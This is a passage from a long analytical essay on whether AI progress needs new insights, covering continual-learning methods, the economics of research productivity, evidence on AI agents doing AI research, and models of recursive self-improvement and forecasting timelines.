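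Nobody has to score the final result, and the student gets a signal at every word instead of once per task. But the student can learn only what the teacher learned from its context. The signal also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher would never have been in that position. Patel mentions that the teacher might fix this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onwards.

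A more speculative idea is for a model to build simulations of its job and practise in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. This uses computation to make up for a lack of experience, but an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

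Google's researchers have changed the network itself. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Their later Nested Learning work gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that resist change. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its versions had only 0.76 to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmarks also didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

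*In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (Chan, ICML 2026) tests a different remedy. If a model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training can direct the update to the weights that matter for that task. Learning from context would then support weight updates rather than being an alternative to them.

No method yet does everything that Asawa's definition requires. Distillation adds knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use replaces them better but works less well when the feedback is noisy. Compressing the context saves computation but doesn't make a model much better at learning new tasks.

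The clearest success in a real product is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Its developer updates the model based on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. All the users teach it the same skill. A single programmer making 1,000 such decisions a day would need about 1,100 years to supply as much data as all the users do in one day. Patel says nobody has yet shown a model that learns different things for different users in this way.

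Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks these are differences of degree. In his reply to Patel, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that people also learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting. He says current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He also gives a calculation that suggests something larger is missing. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, and says companies will soon do training runs of 10^27, over 3,000 times as much. If developers could build AI that learned as well as the brain from the same amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman AI. If something larger is missing, more hardware alone would not supply it, but developers could use that hardware to run the experiments that find it.

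### A test for the ability itself

Testing a system after deleting its notes would show only where its experience is stored. That would hardly matter if a system with notes did every job as well as an experienced employee. A better test would compare how fast systems and people learn the same unfamiliar job, one that requires a skill that is hard to write down.

Patel's macrophage example would make a good test. Researchers could choose a laboratory that prepares its slides in an unusual way, and give a human trainee and several versions of one model the same 20 slides a day, with a biologist's corrections. One version would have frozen weights but could use a long context, notes and retrieval. Another would have the same tools and also update its weights. The researchers would not train any version on extra slides from that laboratory. Every week, the trainee and the models would judge new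 slides. After 50 days the laboratory would change its stain, and the researchers would measure how quickly each recovered. They would also retest the models on unrelated tasks, such as programming, to detect forgetting.

Suppose the trainee and both models start at 60% accuracy, and the trainee reaches 92% after 1,000 slides. If the frozen model also reaches 92% and recovers as fast from the new stain, Lambert is right about this job. If the frozen model stops improving at 75% while the updating version reaches 90% and keeps its programming skill, the weight updates have added something that notes could not. If neither model gets far past 75%, but one trained on a million slides from thousands of laboratories does well from the first day, the fleet is a good substitute only where enough other laboratories do similar work.

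## Whether more researchers produce more ideas

If continual learning needs a new idea, an AI company can hire more people to look for it. Economists have long studied whether hiring more researchers produces more ideas, mostly in fields with better records than AI. Their best-known example is the computer chip.

### Chips and crops

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind this growth by dividing total research spending at dozens of semiconductor firms by the wages of skilled workers. This gives an effective number of researchers for each year, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at the same percentage rate. **Research productivity**, the progress per unit of research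 effort, therefore fell by about 7% a year.

They found the same pattern in farming and in the economy as a whole. Yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold depending on the crop, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. Research effort across the whole economy has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grows more slowly than it did then.

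The effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold in those 43 years, but chips also improved far more than crops did. Density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 14%. Crop yields didn't double once, and at the rates above, a full doubling would have multiplied the effort needed by between 8 and 40.

Chips are probably the best example of an industry paying for progress on a schedule. Engineers had to invent a lot to keep transistor density on trend, including transistors that stand up from the chip's surface, and they did so in time. But the industry had to keep increasing its research effort, and progress would have slowed if its research staff had stayed at the 1971 level.

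### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth instead of counting them, so anything else that holds growth back will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy improved seed, perhaps because trying it is risky. Their yields would stagnate even if plant breeders were doing better than ever.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two by linking US census records of firms to their patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Asterisk, using an earlier version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

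They also looked at how many more patents an individual firm got when it raised its research budget. On average, a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by 2016 (I converted these percentages from their elasticities). These are correlations, so the extra spending may not have caused the extra patents.

The link between a firm's patents and its growth was about as strong as before, but growth from other causes had weakened. Asterisk suggests the market may be responsible, because productive firms now take customers from unproductive ones less readily.

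Bloom and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply, though Fort and colleagues thank Bloom and Jones for comments. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. The objection applies least to the semiconductor result, because chip density is a physical property of the product and depends much less on who wins market share. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas, and that the others may matter more for growth.

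Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose every patent adds one unit to a product's quality. Ten patents improve a product of quality 100 by 10%, but improve a product of quality 1,000 by only 1%. A researcher who produces patents at a steady rate will then produce less and less percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth.

The dispute affects what a large supply of AI researchers could do for the economy. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers would be the obvious remedy if the main constraint were lower gains per researcher. If the constraint is in the market, AI companies could make discoveries quickly and still wait years for the economic effect that defines transformative AI.

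### The Jones equation

Economists often describe the link between effort and progress with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed in 1995. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI can be algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ ÷ A^β.

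The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, there is a **parallelisation penalty**, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers finish a project in half the time, using twice as many researcher-years.

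The exponent β (beta) determines how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time the technology becomes four times as good.

With β between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to *A* in absolute terms as the technology improves, but less in percentage terms. Patents per dollar can then rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. If λ is 1, the chip figures imply a β of about 0.2, which is within that range. The crop figures imply a β between 3 and 5, so for crops the two measures should have fallen together.

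Now suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and that efficiency triples every year, close to the measured rate for language models. On a steady path the growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so effort must also be tripling every year. If the company then freezes its effort, the growth rate after *t* years is:

g(t) = g(0) ÷ (1 + β × g(0) × t)

Here g(0) is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. After five years the growth rate is 1.10 ÷ 3.75, or about 0.29, which is 34% a year.

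| Years after the freeze | Annual growth rate | Total gain, effort frozen | Total gain, effort still tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 103% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 69% | 4.4 | 9 |
| 5 | 34% | 14 | 243 |
| 10 | 18% | 42 | 59,049 |

Progress never stops in this example, but most of the expected gain disappears.

If the company instead doubles its researchers overnight and then lets effort keep tripling each year, progress immediately speeds up by 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. Efficiency then grows at a rate of 4.7-fold a year instead of threefold. The rate falls to 3.4-fold after two years and gradually returns to threefold, because the company has used up easy ideas sooner. In the long run, efficiency is twice what it would have been, which puts the company about seven and a half months ahead. For any values of λ and β, this lead equals the time effort would have taken to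 double anyway.

Past data on steady growth can identify only the ratio of λ to β, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. This matters for forecasts because every row below fits a history in which effort and efficiency both tripled each year.

| λ and β | Immediate speed-up from doubling researchers | Annual growth five years after a freeze |
|---|---|---|
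| 0.25 | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 18% |

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to observe a sudden change in effort, and AI companies have mostly grown without a break.

### Whether large ideas respond to effort

The equation describes a steady flow of improvements, so it suits chip density better than a single missing insight. A forecaster can adapt it by making the hazard rate proportional to L^λ. With the invented 8% rate from earlier and λ at 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the rate to 11.3% and cuts the median wait from 8.7 years to 6.1. If λ is only 0.1 for large ideas, the same doubling cuts the wait to 8.1 years.

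*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, gives some reason to expect that adding researchers to a field will only slightly increase its output of new ideas. Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. They suggest that overloaded readers rely on well-known work, and that so many new papers compete for attention that few become widely known.

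If this is right, a larger field may find a good idea and then fail to notice it. Backpropagation was in print during DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but most funders still preferred rule-based systems. However, citations measure what scientists pay attention to, and a field could make rapid progress while still citing the same classics. A company can also test an unfashionable idea without waiting for the rest of the field to cite it.

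In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to see whether later authors who cite a paper stop citing the work it built on. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. If 60 cite only the new paper, 10 cite both, and 30 cite only the references, the new paper's disruption score is (60 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed roughly constant.

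Much of the decline may come from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, because nobody can cite references that aren't in the database. Old records often lack references. Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that removing such records eliminates most of the decline. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the problem. Alexander Petersen and colleagues separately objected that reference lists have grown. Longer lists create more citations to older work, which pushes scores towards zero even if science hasn't changed.

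Extra researchers may have helped even if the number of highly disruptive papers really did stay constant while science grew. Large ideas may have become harder to find, in which case a smaller workforce would have found fewer of them. The chip data are ambiguous in the same way, because effort rose while progress held steady.

The patent data suggest a stronger response, because breakthrough patents rose faster than research spending. Firms with at least 10,000 workers produced about 70% of them at both the start and the end of the period, so large organisations can evidently produce work that others build on. But manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66%. Some of the rise in breakthroughs may therefore reflect the growth of software, where an early patent will resemble many later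 ones simply because so many people entered the field. Neither citations nor patents give a usable value of λ for an idea as large as the transformer.

### Returns to research at AI companies

For the smaller improvements, several researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to software research. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In models where AI systems do the research themselves, 1 is an important threshold because above it, each round of improvement enables more than enough research to produce the next.

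Tadepalli's own estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms) and staff about 2.4-fold (0.86), so the ratio is 1.07. The table compares this with the estimates that Tadepalli collected from Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate by | Central value | Range |
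|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether the threshold has been passed. But research effort appears to have been much more productive in AI than in crop breeding, where the same ratio was between about 0.2 and 0.3.

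Tadepalli's calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, but companies also bought far more compute for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead use compute for experiments as the only input to their main model. In an appendix, they combine the two inputs, raising each to a power that represents its share of the credit.

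Suppose that researchers and compute each deserve half the credit (these shares are invented), and that compute for experiments has grown fourfold a year. Combined effort then grew by about 1.12 a year in logarithms, and the returns to it are 0.92 ÷ 1.12, or 0.82. Doubling only the researchers would produce half that many doublings of efficiency, 0.41. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 would then overstate the effect of hiring alone by a factor of more than two.

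### Whether researchers can replace compute

The combined model assumes that a company can make up for scarce compute by adding researchers, though with diminishing returns. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the elasticity is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. The table shows how much useful research effort rises when a company adds researchers and keeps its compute fixed, assuming equal weights and no parallelisation penalty.

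| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

When the elasticity is below 1, the gain is capped. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the useful effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute between compute and employees should buy much more compute per employee. They measured how strongly the companies responded and got an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers can readily replace compute.

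Their second specification counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute, because such experiments take more compute as models grow. It gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

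The same purchases can support both answers, as in the case of a hypothetical company with 100 researchers whose wages never change. At first, a unit of compute costs as much as one researcher, a frontier experiment needs one unit, and the company buys 100 units. Some years later, a unit costs a tenth as much, but a frontier experiment needs 100 units. The company still has 100 researchers and now buys 10,000 units.

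The price of raw compute fell tenfold and the company used a hundred times as much per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity measured in raw compute is 2. The price of an experiment rose tenfold, because each one now needs 100 units of compute at a tenth of the old price. The company still runs one experiment per researcher despite the higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0. Similarly, at the real companies, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew so fast that each frontier experiment became more expensive.

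Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that a company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. For the first estimate, companies bought more compute partly because larger models worked better, and the method can wrongly count that as a response to lower prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would put a ceiling on what extra researchers could achieve.

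The better specification may depend on the idea. If small experiments predict what will work in large models, researchers can save compute by choosing and designing their tests more carefully, and raw compute is the right measure. Even if a company's compute stopped growing, hiring more researchers could help it look for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage showed up in small experiments. Finding a mistake like Kaplan's about model size would also require larger experiments, because the mistake hardly mattered in small models.

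## What AI systems contribute to AI research

AI companies can now add research labour without hiring anyone, by running more copies of a model. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A workforce that size won't necessarily find missing insights soon, because not all research labour produces ideas. There is good evidence that AI can write code and run experiments, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which experiments are worth running or propose directions nobody has tried.

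### How much work the companies delegate

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, which is level 4 on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at level 5, at which no person is involved.

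凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method behind Anthropic's figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. So Anthropic reported the figure itself, using its own model's grades. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

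Even an accurate figure would measure the share of work, which can differ from the share of progress. If a project has 100 tasks and one of them is choosing what kind of model to build, an AI could lead the other 99 and still contribute nothing to that choice.

OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, have the same limitation. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least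 one human intervention.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This share probably understates how much the agents contribute to planning, because a decision may take a few hundred words and the code to carry it out a million. Still, OpenAI says people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

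### Writing code and running experiments

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

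The best independent evidence comes from a test without such a score, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personality traits of language models, and the other was how a model that analyses tables could detect that its data had changed in character. The answers weren't online, so an agent could not look them up. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, time on graphics processors and full access to the web. A researcher from each original project then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

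The agents handled all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which a person had to fix. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

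### Choosing experiments

**Research taste** is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed little of it. The graders scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were much like the human authors', but the agents tested them on small datasets, many of them made up for the purpose, and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personality traits set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

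The agents' AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human graders later named. In fifteen rounds of self-review, they never accepted a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers by reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

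Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents' failures were obvious. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan further tests with newer models.

Anthropic has more favourable evidence. It searched real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

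As Anthropic acknowledges, this isn't a fair comparison, because it includes only moments when the person did badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 129 mistakes came from 1,000 decisions, and that Mythos Preview chose worse than the person in a fifth of the other 871. Following its advice would improve about 83 decisions but make 174 worse, so the company would lose overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, at least in small decisions within a project. The test didn't include decisions about which projects are worth starting.

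### Proposing new directions

According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. They proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

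This is the strongest evidence that agents can come up with research ideas, though it is self-reported. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The score probably explains much of the difference from Kirgis and colleagues' results. Agents with a score can try many ideas, most of them bad, and keep whatever raises it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score, so they had to judge whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak, and they repeatedly misjudged this.

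Ideas can also seem better before they are tested than after. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a blind comparison with more than 100 natural language processing researchers, in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. This suggests that ratings of untested ideas are poor evidence of their quality, though the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result is little guide to how good machine ideas are now.

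Some machine-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three that the company Sakana AI submitted to a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues explain why this is also weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

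None of this work produced an idea as important as the transformer. But such ideas appear years apart across the whole field, so even agents as inventive as people would probably not have produced one in the few months they have been able to run experiments on their own.

### When AI research would speed itself up

Even without large ideas, AI might improve its own algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which this acceleration would sustain itself without more researchers or compute.

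Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. This affects the speed of further improvement in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so that they contribute more to research. If the two effects together raise the speed of improvement by more than 1%, growth accelerates. In symbols:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is how fast it is rising (the dA/dt of the Jones equation), and *C* is AI capability. Each ε is an elasticity, so ε(C, A) is the percentage change in capability from a 1% change in efficiency.

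To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it so that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. One is the return to research, or how much efficiency grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Another is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

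The remaining quantity is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain one point. For the product to exceed 1, this quantity must be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues describe this threshold as 15% higher research productivity per point.

At exactly that threshold, tripling efficiency adds 7.1 points. Those points triple the effective research effort, which then triples efficiency again, so each round of improvement produces the next.

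They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, nobody had shown clearly that AI sped up engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that fourfold gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or 0.087 per point. At this rate, tripling efficiency would lead to a further 1.9-fold gain, then a 1.4-fold gain, and progress would fade unless the company added people or compute.

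### How fragile the two numbers are

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for several published estimates of that rate, with the growth of research effort and the 6.5 points unchanged.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the growth rate | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale | 18% |
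| 3-fold a year | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | Whitfill and colleagues | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | Ho (2026) | 7% |

With Ho's latest figure, the threshold falls below 9%, and the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

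The 9% estimate is no more reliable. It rests on a survey in which 130 employees compared their output with what they imagined it would have been without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, mentions METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to 4%. In addition, the survey asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8. Research also depends on compute, so quadrupling employees' output would not quadruple a company's research effort.

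These errors suggest that 9% is too high as an average. But that average covers more than a year, and the threshold applies to the latest point. As an invented example, suppose AI had doubled output by the time models were four points below their present level, and has doubled it again since. The recent figure would then be ln 2 ÷ 4, or 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has probably risen, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

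Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result from a different model, in which an acceleration requires fast enough progress both in the range of research tasks AI can do and in how much it gets done per unit of compute. An acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, and it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

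He estimates how quickly AI will take over research tasks from the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete. He therefore assumes that AI's ability to choose a research direction will follow the same trend as its ability to fix a program. He may be right, but the trend cannot establish this, because researchers can time a person only on a task whose solution they can recognise.

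### A bottleneck in arithmetic

Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if AI improves only part of the technology. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and the total cost is the sum of their costs. If *A1* and *A2* are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If *A1* and *A2* both start at 1, each process uses one unit of compute, for a total of two, and *A* is 0.5. Now suppose agents improve *A2* but cannot improve *A1*.

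| A2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33-fold |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82-fold |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.98-fold |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 2-fold |

A hundredfold improvement in one process not quite doubles overall efficiency, and no further improvement in that process can raise the gain above twofold. The first doubling of *A2* raises overall efficiency by a third, so someone who saw only that doubling might expect many more such gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt.

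They expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model, where a proper test may need a large training run. If the missing insight concerns model design, it belongs to *A1*.

The arithmetic is more encouraging in two ways. First, the size of the spurt depends on how resources are divided between the processes at the start. If the process that agents can improve takes nine of every ten units, a hundredfold improvement in it raises overall efficiency 9.2-fold. Second, progress on the neglected process becomes more valuable as the other improves. With an equal split, doubling *A1* at the start would raise overall efficiency by a third, but once *A2* has reached 100, doubling *A1* nearly doubles it. A company would then have a strong reason to move its best people to the neglected process.

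When AI speeds up one part of research, the slower parts can limit overall progress. Anthropic found that human review became the constraint once Claude was producing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Whether agents will find the missing insights

Agents may go on to do the creative part too. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods and model designs can produce the judgement needed to choose problems, but suggests that taste might be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Like Clark, it also says that most progress is incremental and doesn't depend on rare large ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe another route, in which a system that is good only at improving benchmark scores happens to discover something close to continual learning.

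The opposite conclusion is that agents will speed up every part of AI research except finding new insights. They have done best on problems where results can be scored, and nobody knows how to score a research direction before the results are in, which may take years. Autonomous work on algorithms may also run out of easy gains quickly. Anthropic describes a future, which it considers unlikely, where more compute and data do not produce good judgement. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

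Current evidence does not settle this. There is now little doubt about the agents' engineering ability, and their judgement is improving on the one measure Anthropic has published. But that measure covers small decisions, and when Kirgis and colleagues let agents make larger ones, the agents chose badly.

Even agents with no research taste could bring an insight sooner by testing people's ideas. If a researcher spends one day choosing each idea and four days testing it, handing the testing to agents would let her try five times as many ideas. At the invented hazard rate of 8% a year, the median wait for an insight is 8.7 years. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the number of ideas tried, it becomes 40%, and the median wait falls to 1.7 years. The real gain would be smaller, because her additional ideas would be less promising and each test uses compute. If the insight is something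 no researcher would think to try, faster testing would not shorten the 8.7-year wait.

So cheap testing should help more with continual learning, for which researchers already have several candidate methods, than with a problem that has none. It would help least if the right test needs a frontier-sized training run, as correcting Kaplan's rule for model size did.

AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. For each change that made a new model better, a company could also record whether a person or an agent first proposed it and how much compute it saved. If agents proposed most of the small savings and none of the large ones, the 26% that Claude leads would be a poor basis for predicting when the next large idea will come.

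## How timeline forecasters put the distinction into numbers

Anyone who forecasts advanced AI has to assume something about missing insights, but few forecasters give the assumption a number. Some extend a trend and use judgement to allow for the chance that it will stop unless someone finds a new idea. Others think finding the new idea is the main obstacle and try to estimate how long that will take. The first group tends to expect a major milestone around 2030, while some of the second group expect AGI around 2075.

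### Extending a trend to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped build, starts from METR's measurements of **time horizon**. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters extend the trend until it reaches the level they think is required for an **automated coder**, an AI system that could replace all of an AI developer's human programmers.

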